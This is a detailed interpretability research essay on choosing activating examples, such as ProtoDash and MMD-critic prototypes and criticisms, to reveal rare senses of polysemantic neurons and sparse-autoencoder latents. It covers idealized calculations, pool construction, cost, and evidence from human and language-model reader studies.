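The main baseline, in the middle column, is NeuronScope without its last step, rewriting descriptions with feedback. Both versions use the same groups, so the comparison shows that rewriting makes descriptions more accurate, by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, but it doesn't test whether splitting a neuron into groups helps. That would require the score of a single description of the whole neuron. An appendix lists NeuronScope's descriptions of a few Llama neurons beside those of an earlier method, but without scores.

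Those examples suggest that the groups are often not separate senses. The earlier method described one neuron as activating on the names of particular American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gives three descriptions, each broader than the one before: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and the names of any towns in the world. The three groups for another neuron were ordinary words with altered spelling, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. These look like aspects of a single sense, something like "odd spelling". A third neuron is a better candidate for polysemanticity. Its descriptions are about carrying out steps in order, the word "succession", and combining two items in a video game, although even these share the idea of a series or combination.

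The counts in the table therefore probably overstate the number of senses. It is not clear why Llama neurons have twice as many groups as the others. They might be more polysemantic, which would also fit PRISM's similarity scores. But Llama also has the lowest prediction scores of the three models, so the extra groups may partly reflect scattered guesses about neurons that the language model couldn't explain.

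Grouping hypotheses can also drop a sense. In the one example that *NeuronScope* traces from start to finish, the first hypothesis was that a Llama neuron activates on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", and the other two were about comments and incomplete passages in computer code. GPT-4o split the three hypotheses into 16 conditions, two of them about calculation. Clustering then produced six descriptions, all about code or its symbols, including two about comments, and none about calculation. The first hypothesis may have been wrong, or the words may have appeared inside code comments, but the final list gives no sign of that hypothesis. HDBSCAN discards points that don't belong to a dense group, which removes noise but can also remove a sense that only one or two conditions mention.

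### What this means for choosing prototypes

PRISM's results give some reason to expect that selecting examples by similarity would help explain ordinary neurons. A good description of a GPT-2 XL neuron is easier to find from five separate clusters of examples than from one mixed set, even after allowing for luck. A prototype method would probably draw on the same groups if it used the same embedding. PRISM did no better than a single description on SAE latents, so there is no such evidence for them so far.

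The samples may miss the most important latents, though. Zhang and Wang (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026) studied hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. The ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. A random sample of 20 latents from an SAE with 16,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of those ten. Tests of prototypes on SAEs should deliberately include these latents, since a single description seems most likely to fail on them.

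Changing the selection method would not add examples that are missing from the pool. MMD-critic chooses prototypes that match the collection they come from, so if that collection is the top 1% of excerpts, the prototypes will represent only that 1%. *DUNE* has the same limitation because it clusters only the strongest activations of each image unit, and it notes that using more of them may capture a wider variety of concepts. For a feature whose senses activate it at different strengths, widening the pool may matter more than replacing k-means with a better method.

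Prototype methods would show the relative sizes of the groups, which PRISM's output leaves out. PRISM writes one description per cluster, whether the cluster has 20 excerpts or 600, so a reader can't tell the main sense from a minor one. MMD-critic would give the larger group more prototypes, and ProtoDash would give its prototypes more total weight. PRISM could give much the same information without a new algorithm by printing each cluster's size next to its description.

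## Would prototypes and criticisms expose rare senses and outlier activations?

Nobody seems to have run ProtoDash on the activating examples of a real feature, so the best available answer comes from calculation. The toy pool is too small for this because one excerpt makes up 10% of it. Suppose instead that the pool is very large and contains a main sense A, with share $\pi_A$, and a rare sense, with share $\pi_s$. Any two examples of the same sense have similarity $\rho$, and examples of different senses have similarity 0. Real pools are messier, and some of the differences change the answer.

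### How long a rare sense waits for a prototype

At each step, ProtoDash adds the example with the largest gradient, which is the example's average similarity to the pool minus its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen. Suppose the first $m$ prototypes all come from the main sense.

1. A main-sense example has average similarity $\rho\pi_A$ to the pool. (Its similarity of 1 with itself makes no difference in a large pool.)
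2. By symmetry, all $m$ prototypes get the same weight $w$. Refitting brings their gradients to zero, so $w\,(1+(m-1)\rho) = \rho\pi_A$.
3. The gradient of any other main-sense example is then $\rho\pi_A - m\rho w$, which simplifies to $\rho\pi_A\,(1-\rho)/(1+(m-1)\rho)$.
4. A rare example resembles none of the prototypes, so its gradient stays at $\rho\pi_s$.

The rare sense gets its first prototype when its gradient is the larger one:

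$$\pi_s > \frac{\pi_A(1-\rho)}{1+(m-1)\rho} \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m > \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\left(\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_s}-1\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, a 5% sense beside a 95% one first appears as the sixth prototype, and a 1% sense beside a 99% one first appears as the twenty-sixth.

MMD-critic gives a different result because it weights all prototypes equally. A similar calculation with its objective $J$ shows that it selects a rare example once $m/(m+1) > \pi_A - \pi_s$, for any $\rho$. The rare sense therefore appears when its proportional share of the display reaches about half a prototype. ProtoGreedy, the slower search that refits the weights for every candidate, is the last of the three to select the rare sense.

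| Method ($\rho$ = 0.8) | Main-sense examples before a 5% sense appears | Before a 1% sense appears |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoDash | 5 | 25 |
| MMD-critic's prototypes | 9 or 10 | 49 or 50 |
| ProtoGreedy | 10 | 55 |
| Random draws, on average | 19 | 99 |

Oddly, ProtoGreedy searches more carefully than ProtoDash but is worse at finding the rare sense. After five main-sense prototypes, adding a sixth would raise the objective by 0.0027, because it helps average out the quirks of the others, while adding a rare-sense example would raise it by only 0.0008. ProtoGreedy compares these gains directly, so it picks the main-sense example. ProtoDash uses only gradients, which happen to favour the rare sense.

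The usual ways of using ProtoDash could undo this advantage. Gurumoorthy and colleagues stopped at 200 prototypes for the digits and ten for the health questionnaires because adding more barely improved the objective. The first prototype of a 5% sense improves the objective by about 0.2%, so a rule like this might well stop before reaching it. Their other method, choosing too many prototypes and keeping those with the highest weights, is worse. With twelve prototypes, eleven come from the main sense and have weight 0.084 each, while the rare one has weight 0.04, so keeping the top six removes the rare sense completely.

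The waiting time also depends heavily on $\rho$. At 0.5, ProtoDash selects 19 prototypes before it reaches the 5% sense and 99 before the 1% sense, the same as the average for random draws. At 0.95, it selects one and six. The wait is also longer if the rare sense is loosely connected. If its members have similarity 0.4 to each other instead of 0.8, ProtoDash selects ten prototypes before the 5% sense. A similarity of 0.6 between unrelated excerpts, which some embeddings produce, shortens the wait to three prototypes for the 5% sense and about fourteen for the 1% sense.

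Under the same assumptions, farthest-point selection, an equal-quality DPP and facility location would all show the rare sense second, however rare it is. For facility location, this depends on the main sense having no structure of its own. If the 95% sense consists of two equal facets, with similarity 0.8 within a facet and 0.7 between them, covering the second facet adds 0.0475 per pool example and covering the rare sense adds 0.04. Facility location would then show the second facet second and the rare sense third, which is still early. The danger for farthest-point selection and the DPP is again stray excerpts.

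### What criticisms add

MMD-critic's criticisms should be good at finding a sense that the prototypes missed. Suppose that every prototype comes from the main sense. The witness function compares an example's average similarity to the pool with its average similarity to the prototypes, which gives

$$f(\text{main}) = \rho\pi_A - \rho = -\rho\pi_s, \qquad f(\text{rare}) = \rho\pi_s - 0 = \rho\pi_s.$$

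For a 5% sense these values are −0.04 and +0.04. MMD-critic ranks candidates by absolute value, so the rare sense and the main one tie. The result is worse with three senses. If their shares are 90%, 5% and 5%, the main sense scores −0.08 and the two missing senses score +0.04 each, so the first criticism is another example of the main sense, which the reader has already seen.

Keeping the sign solves this problem. In the idealized pool, five prototypes and one signed criticism would reveal even a 1% sense, while ProtoDash alone would need 26 prototypes.

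Real similarities vary, though. Suppose the similarity between two main-sense excerpts has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.02. An excerpt's average similarity to five prototypes then has a standard deviation of about 0.009, and the most unusual of a thousand excerpts will be about 0.03 away from the mean. A 5% sense still stands out, because the highest main-sense witness value is about −0.01. A 1% sense has a witness value of only 0.008, while the highest main-sense value is about +0.02, so the first criticism would be an unusual example of the main sense. It would take about 17 prototypes for the 1% sense to become the first criticism. Facets would increase the variation, so I suspect signed criticisms are useful for senses with a share of several percent and unreliable below that.

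In a pool of 1,000 examples, a lone outlier has a witness value of $1/n$, or 0.001, while a sense that makes up 5% of the pool scores 40 times as much. The witness function therefore ranks single outliers behind every uncovered group. ProtoDash has the same weakness, since its gradient for an outlier is also $1/n$. If the main sense made up 95% of the pool, ProtoDash would select about 190 main-sense prototypes before the outlier.

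However, the log determinant in the criticism objective rules out a second chess excerpt, as it did in the toy pool, so an outlier comes next despite its tiny witness value. The criticisms after it are also outliers, in arbitrary order. Without the determinant, a case Jitkrittum (2017) raises in the slides *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, all 50 excerpts of the 5% sense in this pool would come before the first outlier.

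The second list is better, but it doesn't show that the chess excerpt comes from a group of 50 while the bus timetable is alone. It would help to print $n f(x)$ beside each criticism, which is roughly the number of similar examples in the pool (40 for the chess excerpt and 1 for the timetable). For outliers, it is probably best simply to list the examples with no close neighbour and sort them by activation. Those that activate the feature strongly are worth looking at, while the weak ones are likely to be noise.

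### Choosing the pool

All of these results depend on the rare sense's share of the pool, so the choice of pool matters as much as the choice of method. A pool of strong activations is cleaner than one that includes weaker activations. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one latent's strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its activations between 1.58 and 2.02 concern international conflict more generally. Another latent's strongest activations are about the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker ones are about spacecraft. The paper describes this pattern as common, so widening the pool would add facets and noise along with any new senses.

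Selecting prototypes separately from each quartile would not expose a rare sense with fewer examples, unless we knew in advance which quartile to search. A sense confined to one quartile has four times its overall share there, so a sense with a 5% share overall would be the second pick in its quartile. But two picks from each quartile make eight prototypes, while selecting from the whole pool would take six. A 1% sense would need 28 instead of 26.

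The pool also has to be large. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, in batches of 256 tokens. In the SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30% of latents activated no more than 200 times, and 15% never activated. A sense that accounts for 1% of a latent's activations would have about two examples in a pool of 200, too few to recognize as a sense. On another corpus, closer to the SAE's training data, the shares fell to 15% and 1%. With batches of 1,024 tokens on the original corpus, 5% of latents never activated. The number of examples therefore depends on the source of the text and the batch length as well as the number of tokens.

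Even deterministic selection can give unstable results, because the corpus is itself a random sample. Van der Ben and colleagues scored each latent's "purity", meaning how exclusively its high activations belong to the concept in its description. The random draw of examples accounted for 67% of the variance in this score on one model and 62% on the other. The top-ranked latents on one draw did not reliably overlap with those on another. Running the selection on two separate halves of the corpus would show whether the same rare sense appears in both.

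Duplicates need to be removed before selection. If 50 of 1,000 excerpts are copies of the same licence notice, they have similarity 1 to one another, so the notice has a gradient of 0.05 and ranks above a genuine 5% sense, which has 0.04. The Snoop Dogg question that accounted for 56 of BERT's top activations would behave the same way. Several activating tokens in one document cause a milder version of the problem, and keeping only the strongest token per document would mostly solve it.

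Filtering can remove too much, however. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how much text two activating examples of the same latent share, counting only runs of words that end at the activating token. About 18% of pairs shared at least two tokens, and 3.7% shared at least five. Latents often respond to fixed phrases, so a filter that compares whole excerpts is safer than one that removes every pair with a few tokens in common, which would delete real evidence.

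### The cost for millions of features

Selection itself takes little compute. For a pool of $n$ examples and $m$ prototypes, Gurumoorthy and colleagues give a running time proportional to $n(n+m^2)+m^4$. With 1,000 examples and ten prototypes, that is about 1.1 million steps, nearly all of them for computing similarities. A plain inner-product kernel needs fewer steps, because an example's average similarity to the pool is its inner product with the pool's average vector.

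The embeddings take more compute, but they can be reused across latents. Ten million tokens make 312,500 excerpts of 32 tokens, and a sentence embedder needs to process each excerpt only once, however many latents the excerpt activates. Using the network's own vectors removes the need for an embedder but takes more storage. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the vectors for 10 million tokens take up about 82 gigabytes.

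Most of the money is spent running the language model that reads the examples. Paulo and colleagues show it 40 examples of 32 tokens each, and estimate a cost of \$200 per million latents. Adding five criticisms would increase the number of examples in the prompt by an eighth, which would add perhaps \$25 per million latents. *FADE* (2025) found that giving the explainer more examples improved its descriptions and raised the cost.

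With 40 examples and $\rho$ at 0.8, ProtoDash can show both the 5% sense and the 1% sense. Forty random draws would miss the 1% sense two times out of three. The advantage shrinks quickly for smaller displays, and with ten examples ProtoDash also misses the 1% sense.

Paulo and colleagues also found that drawing the examples evenly from each tenth of the activation range can make the descriptions too broad to be meaningful. Criticisms could have the same effect. A model that receives 39 recipes and one chess excerpt, with no indication of which is the exception, might write "texts with step-by-step instructions". The criticisms should probably have their own heading in the prompt.

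### Is it a rare sense or noise?

A small group of similar excerpts is evidence of a sense only if the group is more common in the pool than in the corpus. Even a latent that activated at random would have coherent groups in its pool, such as football reports, because the pool would be a random sample of the corpus, which contains many such groups. Fifty chess excerpts in a pool of 1,000 are very strong evidence if chess makes up 0.1% of the corpus, because noise would produce about one. Ten excerpts on a topic that makes up 0.5% of the corpus are much weaker evidence, because noise would produce five on average, and ten or more about 3% of the time. Among the dozens of topics in a pool, one or two would reach this level by luck.

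*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) uses a similar comparison to score image neurons. It uses CLIP embeddings to measure how distinct a neuron's prototype images are, and calibrates the score against what would appear by chance. The paper recommends using the score to quickly find candidates for closer study, which seems sensible.

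Another check is to write new texts like the suspicious group and see whether they activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical latent activates in less than 0.01% of relevant contexts, so even two activations in ten new texts would rule out random noise.

Finding the same group of weak activations in new texts would not rule out interference. Templeton and colleagues suggest that some weak activations may happen because the directions of different latents aren't exactly at right angles, so an input for one concept slightly activates the latent for another. Interference from a single concept would produce a coherent group of weak activations that would also appear in new texts, and the group would look just like a rare sense whatever method selected the examples.

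Telling them apart requires the causal test in Barez and colleagues' definition of polysemanticity. For the chess excerpts, researchers would set the feature to zero and check whether the model's predictions about chess change. The definition also requires large activations for both concepts, so a group that activates the feature only weakly wouldn't count even if the intervention had some effect. This seems slightly too strict to me, given the evidence that weak activations can add up to a large effect.

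### What no selection can show

No method can select an input that isn't in the corpus, as with BERT's dated events and the Quora questions. But if a sense doesn't appear in 10 million independent tokens, we can say with 95% confidence that it activates the feature on fewer than three in 10 million tokens of similar text. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of text, such as computer code when the corpus is news.

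The other gap is harder to notice. A display of activating examples contains no inputs that *should* activate the feature but don't. Someone who sees ten excerpts about watermelons will assume that the latent activates on watermelons in general. Tian and colleagues tested whether this is true by measuring a latent's *sensitivity*, the share of new, similar texts that activate it:

1. Collect 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. Cut each one to the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
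2. Show these to GPT-4.1-mini, without any description of the latent, and ask for ten new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the model and count how many activate the latent.

Leaving out the description keeps a bad description from lowering the score of a good latent. In early tests, adding automated descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

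The main study used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well. But of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. These latents look clear in a display but don't activate on many of the inputs a reader would expect.

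To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". This is fairly convincing evidence that the texts weren't bad imitations, although the sample is small.

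Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept such as mathematics stays inactive when a more specific one, such as a latent for algebra, is active. The display for "mathematics" would then lack algebra examples, and no criticism could show that they were missing.

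The real figures may well be lower. The study excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples, and those that often failed to activate on their own shortened excerpts. These filters removed 51% of latents from the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% from those with a million. The remaining sample is biased towards common and simple latents. The 15 examples also favour strong activations, so the scores mostly reflect the main sense. Repeating the procedure with only the rare group as input would measure the sensitivity of the rare sense.

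Selection could help with near misses if the pool also contained inactive inputs. For example, we could search the GPT-written texts for ones that closely resemble the prototypes but don't activate the feature, and show a few of them with a label. But these examples would illustrate the limits of the feature, which is a different question, and they need their own space.

### A test with known answers

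The calculations above make predictions that researchers could test without knowing the true senses of any real feature. The idea is to build polysemantic features out of simple ones:

1. Choose two SAE latents with clear and unrelated meanings, say recipes and chess.
2. Define a merged feature whose activation is the larger of the two, after multiplying the chess latent's activation by some constant $c$.
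3. Sample the pool so that chess has a chosen share, such as 5% or 1%, and add some random excerpts with low activations as noise.
4. Give the pool to each selection method with the same budget $k$, and count how many of the two senses appear.

Changing $c$ changes how much the senses overlap in activation, which should strongly affect top-k but have no effect on MMD-critic or ProtoDash. With $k=10$ and $\rho$ near 0.8, ProtoDash should include the 5% sense every time, MMD-critic's prototypes about half the time, and random sampling 40% of the time. Both prototype methods should miss the 1% sense, and random sampling should include it about 10% of the time. If the results differ much from these predictions, real similarities are too irregular for the idealized pool to be a useful guide.

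The test needs controls. Unmerged latents would show how often a method presents a false second sense, and merging two closely related latents would show whether it mistakes facets of one sense for separate senses. But the senses of a merged feature are probably easier to tell apart than those of a real one, whose senses may have something in common that no one has noticed.

I found no study that has done this for example selection, but some have built units with known meanings to test descriptions. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 artificial functions, including 60 that respond to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or botany. A language model, Vicuna-13B, computes their output, the probability that a word is associated with either concept. Other language models then try to work out what each function does.

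Good examples made a large difference in *FIND*. On functions that respond to concepts, GPT-4's success rate was 0.56 when it chose its own test words and 0.89 when it received ten words with their outputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated. However, if a function responds to two concepts, two related words can show at most one example of each, and nobody varied how the words were chosen. The scoring is also lenient towards half-right answers. A grading model uses the description to pick the matching word out of three. If the test words were split evenly between two concepts, a description of only one would get about two thirds right, because the grading model would guess a third of the remaining words correctly.

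*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) does something similar with images. It uses 85 artificial neurons, with an object detector's confidence as the activation. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two ("trains OR instruments"), and some to a concept only when another is present. The agent, MAIA, can look at each neuron's 15 top-activating images and generate or edit images to test its ideas. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier method, MILAN, 73% of the time. Removing either the top images or the ability to generate new ones lowered MAIA's performance.

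These neurons would be a convenient starting point, since a researcher could replace the top 15 images with 15 chosen by MMD-critic or ProtoDash and keep the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The researcher could then use the artificial neurons that respond to either of two concepts to test whether the new selection reveals the second concept more often.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a larger but more abstract alternative. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 features with known firing rates, so we could choose any rare sense for a merged feature. There is no text for a reader to look at, but the test only has to count which features the selected vectors came from. The benchmark currently matches each SAE latent to the single feature it fits best, so a latent's response to a second feature counts only as an error. We would need a new score to credit a display for revealing that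 second feature.

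## Do criticisms and diverse examples help the reader?

A display can include every sense of a feature and still mislead, because the reader may overlook an excerpt that shows one of those senses or take it for a mistake. Only tests with readers can show whether this happens, and there are few of them. PRISM's human check, for instance, involved six features and one co-author.

### The MMD-critic pilot

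Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a person can predict its results correctly and quickly. In their pilot study, each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, plus one new photograph. Participants chose which group the photograph came from, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time.

The groups appeared in four versions: all the images (100 per species), prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, and random images. The last three versions contained the same number of images, so each criticism replaced a prototype. Four men each saw all four versions, in a balanced order to cancel out practice effects. Each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice.

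| Version | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random images | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

Participants were most accurate when they saw criticisms, but fastest with prototypes alone. One said that criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features in the prototypes. Criticisms could plausibly help in this way because they show which properties can vary.

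The data don't support a much stronger conclusion. If each man's 18 scored questions covered the four versions evenly, each version received about 18 answers, and the gap between 87.5% and 75% is about two answers. The standard deviation of 41 points is also suspicious. If it describes differences between the four men, one of them got at most about 15% right with prototypes alone, which is no better than guessing, while the other three averaged about 95%. The whole advantage of criticisms could then come from one person. Even the gap between 87.5% and 55% is statistically borderline with so few answers.

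Jitkrittum lists the "3-4 human subjects" among the open questions about the paper, and one slide gives the number as three. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and planned a larger one.

### A larger test on ImageNet

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran nearly the same task with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw six classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with six images per class, and assigned a new image to one of the classes. The six images were either all prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. Stock and Cisse compared three ways of choosing them:

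- *MMD-critic*, as described earlier.
- *Confidence*. Prototypes are images that the classifier labels with a probability above 0.9, and criticisms are images for which the probability is below 0.1.
- *Adversarial*. An algorithm changes each image in tiny steps designed to fool the classifier. Prototypes are images that the classifier still gets right after ten steps, and criticisms are images that it gets wrong after one.

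They kept only answers that took between 20 seconds and three minutes, which left 1,600.

| Method | Six prototypes | Three prototypes, three criticisms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% | −2.54 |
| Confidence | 52.44% | 49.36% | −3.08 |
| Adversarial | 55.02% | 57.06% | +2.04 |

Workers who saw six random images per class got 49.80% right.

Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms always helps, but their own table shows lower accuracy with criticisms for two of the three methods. The differences are too small to show that criticisms either help or hurt. The table gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 points for each condition. Individual right-or-wrong answers would have a standard deviation of about 50 points, so 3.2 must be the standard error of the mean, which is consistent with about 230 answers per condition. The 95% interval for the effect of MMD-critic's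 criticisms then runs from −11.5 to +6.5 points. Even the largest gap in the table, between 57.06% and 49.36%, isn't significant at the 5% level.

The study therefore suggests that criticisms are unlikely to help by as much as the pilot's 12.5 points, at least on this task, but it doesn't show that they hurt. Prototypes also had a much smaller advantage over random images, 3.4 points instead of 20.

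I think the task itself limits how much criticisms can help. The new image is a random member of its class, so it is usually typical, and a criticism helps only with unusual images. The same would be true of a feature. If a secondary sense makes up 5% of the activating examples, showing it can improve a reader's predictions on random activating examples by at most five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55%, a study needs almost 1,600 answers per condition, as many as Stock and Cisse had in total. Drawing half of the test examples from the rare sense would require far fewer answers.

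Criticisms did help Stock and Cisse themselves when they used the adversarial method to look for biases in the classifier's idea of basketball. In the training images for that class, 53% show at least one black person and 55% at least one white person. Among the prototypes they inspected, the figures were 78% and 44%, and among the criticisms they were about 20% and 90%. Neither the prototypes nor the criticisms would have been as informative without the other. The pattern was also specific enough to check with a separate test. They collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet, and the classifier labelled the ones with black people as basketball and the others as something else.

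### Other studies of human readers

No later study seems to have repeated Kim and colleagues' comparison with many more people. The larger studies cover related questions. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared normative and comparative example drawings in a study of 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw and a network guesses the subject. It did not compare displays with and without criticisms.

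In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), participants predicted an image classifier's answers. Seeing examples made no significant difference overall. Examples that a model of the learner had picked as helpful improved predictions, but only for images the classifier got right (p < 0.0001, against p = 0.08 for those it got wrong). The paper proposes that people assume the classifier sees things as they do, and that good examples reinforce this belief. This is discouraging for explaining a feature's secondary senses, where the feature doesn't behave as the reader expects.

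Interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, suggest that varied examples can help readers without instruction when the examples clearly belong together. One participant saw pictures of the same bird species in different colours and concluded that the male and female look different, which is like discovering a facet of a feature. But most participants didn't understand what "typical example" meant, so they didn't use the examples to look for problems in the model. A heading like "criticisms" would probably confuse them more. "These also activate the feature, but resemble none of the above" would be clearer.

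Examples from the edge of a category may be more useful than typical or odd ones. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites research from 2004 in which examples near the boundary between two classes often gave people more insight than examples nearest to the case in question. For a feature, the boundary examples would be excerpts that activate it weakly and similar excerpts that don't activate it.

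### Which examples do people choose?

Qiu and colleagues also asked 24 adults to choose examples in their study of invented creatures, which compared facility location with other criteria. The participants imagined they were astrobiologists teaching trainees to recognize an alien species, and picked one, two or three examples from each row of gradually changing images.

When people could choose only one image, they disagreed. The middle image was the most popular, with 26.4% of choices, followed by the two end images with 12.5% each. When they could choose two, the most popular selection was both ends, and with three it was both ends and the middle.

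To compare people with the selection criteria, Qiu and colleagues measured each selection's average distance from the middle and how far apart its most distant images were. The table gives the average difference between each criterion and the participants on these two measures, using similarities from a vision transformer. The scales run from 0 to 1, and lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Criterion | Two examples | Three examples |
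|---|---|---|
| Most typical images | 0.425 | 0.517 |
| Largest sum of distances | 0.180 | 0.039 |
| Facility location | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Facility location plus sum of distances | 0.063 | 0.040 |

Choosing the most typical images was clearly the worst match to the examples people chose for teaching, since people don't usually teach a category with three nearly identical average examples. With two examples, facility location, which picks images that represent the whole set, matched people's choices better than pure diversity. With three, the criteria other than typicality were practically tied. When similarities came from ResNet-50, facility location and the combination were again closer to people's choices than typicality or diversity alone.

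This is evidence only about teachers, because no one tested whether the trainees would learn more from these choices. The creatures also vary along a single dimension, with no rare group or outlier, so the study doesn't show whether people would use one of three examples for a sense with a 5% share. But the teachers' choices marked the limits of a category, which suggests a risk. If readers expect examples to do this, they may mistake an unlabelled bus timetable for the edge of the feature's meaning and look for one concept that covers both recipes and timetables.

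### Do language models write better descriptions from varied examples?

The evidence is better for language models as readers. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B describe each latent from 40 activating examples, chosen in one of three ways. They tested the descriptions on 100 activating excerpts (ten from each tenth of the activation range) and 100 inactive ones, using three scores. Detection is the test described earlier. In *fuzzing*, the grading model sees excerpts with some words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. The *embedding* score measures how much closer the description's vector is to activating excerpts than to inactive ones. The table shows the medians over roughly 500 latents.

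| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Evenly from quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Description of a random latent | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Showing examples with varied activation levels improves two of the scores by 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers the third by about as much. The improvement is roughly the same as the gain from showing 40 examples instead of 10 (0.73 to 0.76 for fuzzing) and is small compared with the differences between latents. As in EleutherAI's earlier test, descriptions based on the top examples missed more of the weakly activating excerpts but were better at rejecting inactive ones.

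Two latents show effects that are not visible in the medians. For the first, the top examples produced a description about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range produced a description that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. These additions are related to buffers by spelling, not meaning, so the varied examples revealed something that the top examples left out.

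The second latent responds to food, often leftovers, and it shows that more varied examples can make a description much worse. The language model wrote a clear description when it saw the top examples, and that description scored 0.89 on detection. When it saw examples from the whole range, it wrote about "tokens" near prepositions and articles that signal possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, barely above chance.

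Since nobody knows in advance which kind of latent they have, a sensible approach would be to write one description from each selection and keep the one that scores better on new excerpts, but the scores are noisy. Five times for each feature, Van der Ben and colleagues drew ten random examples from its top 100 and scored the resulting description. Stable differences between features accounted for only about 18% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia-160M and about 7% on the larger Apertus-8B. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, Pythia would need about 14 draws per feature to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for "good".

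Some of that noise comes from the test, since each detection score used only ten activating and ten inactive excerpts. The ten activating excerpts were also the feature's strongest, so describing a secondary sense that activates the feature more weakly would not raise the score. Comparing the descriptions with each other wouldn't reveal the problem, because they stayed similar even when their scores varied.

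None of these comparisons chose examples by their similarity to one another. The closest evidence comes from work that explains a language model's output by showing the training documents that influenced it. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) introduces a score for how useful a set of documents is as an explanation. By this score, common selection strategies often do worse than picking at random. A strategy that balances influence on the output with representativeness made better use of the limited space than taking the highest-ranked documents. If activation stands in for influence, this strategy resembles facility location weighted by activation. But the evidence is a computed score, and it concerns a different kind of explanation.

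### Testing readers without a description

A written description adds its own errors, so it is hard to tell whether a bad score comes from the examples or the description. Paulo and Belrose avoid this by calling a latent interpretable if a person can tell activating from inactive examples without writing a description. In the version of their odd-one-out test published at ICLR 2026, the four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the activation range. Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges for 105 latents and were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest tenth.

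Language models can replace people here, since their scores again agreed closely with the human ones. A small embedding model's scores also agreed closely with the human ones (a correlation of 0.78) after Paulo and Belrose trained it on examples with marked tokens.

In a variant of the task, all five excerpts activate the latent, and the odd one out comes from a different tenth by activation strength. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. When four came from the weakest tenth and one from the strongest, it was right only 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The strongest excerpts seem to resemble one another so much that a weak one stands out, while the weak ones seem too varied for a strong one to stand out. Showing top examples is therefore likely to make the feature look more uniform than it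 is.

The intruder test is lenient towards polysemantic features. Suppose that a feature has two equally common senses, and that the judge picks the excerpt that resembles none of the others. If the feature's four excerpts split 2–2 between the senses, or all share one sense, the intruder is obvious. If they split 3–1, which happens half the time, the judge has to guess between the intruder and the one excerpt with the other sense. The feature therefore scores 75%, which is above the human average for real latents. A feature whose second sense accounts for 5% of its excerpts scores 91%.

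With some changes, the test could compare selection methods directly:

1. Split a feature's activating examples into two halves, and have each method choose a display from the first half.
2. Show the reader one display and two new excerpts, an activating one from the second half and an inactive one, and ask which of them activates the feature.
3. Group the second half by similarity and draw equally from each group, so that a rare sense counts as much as the main one.
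4. Make some of the inactive excerpts close in topic to the activating ones, so that a vague idea of the feature isn't enough.

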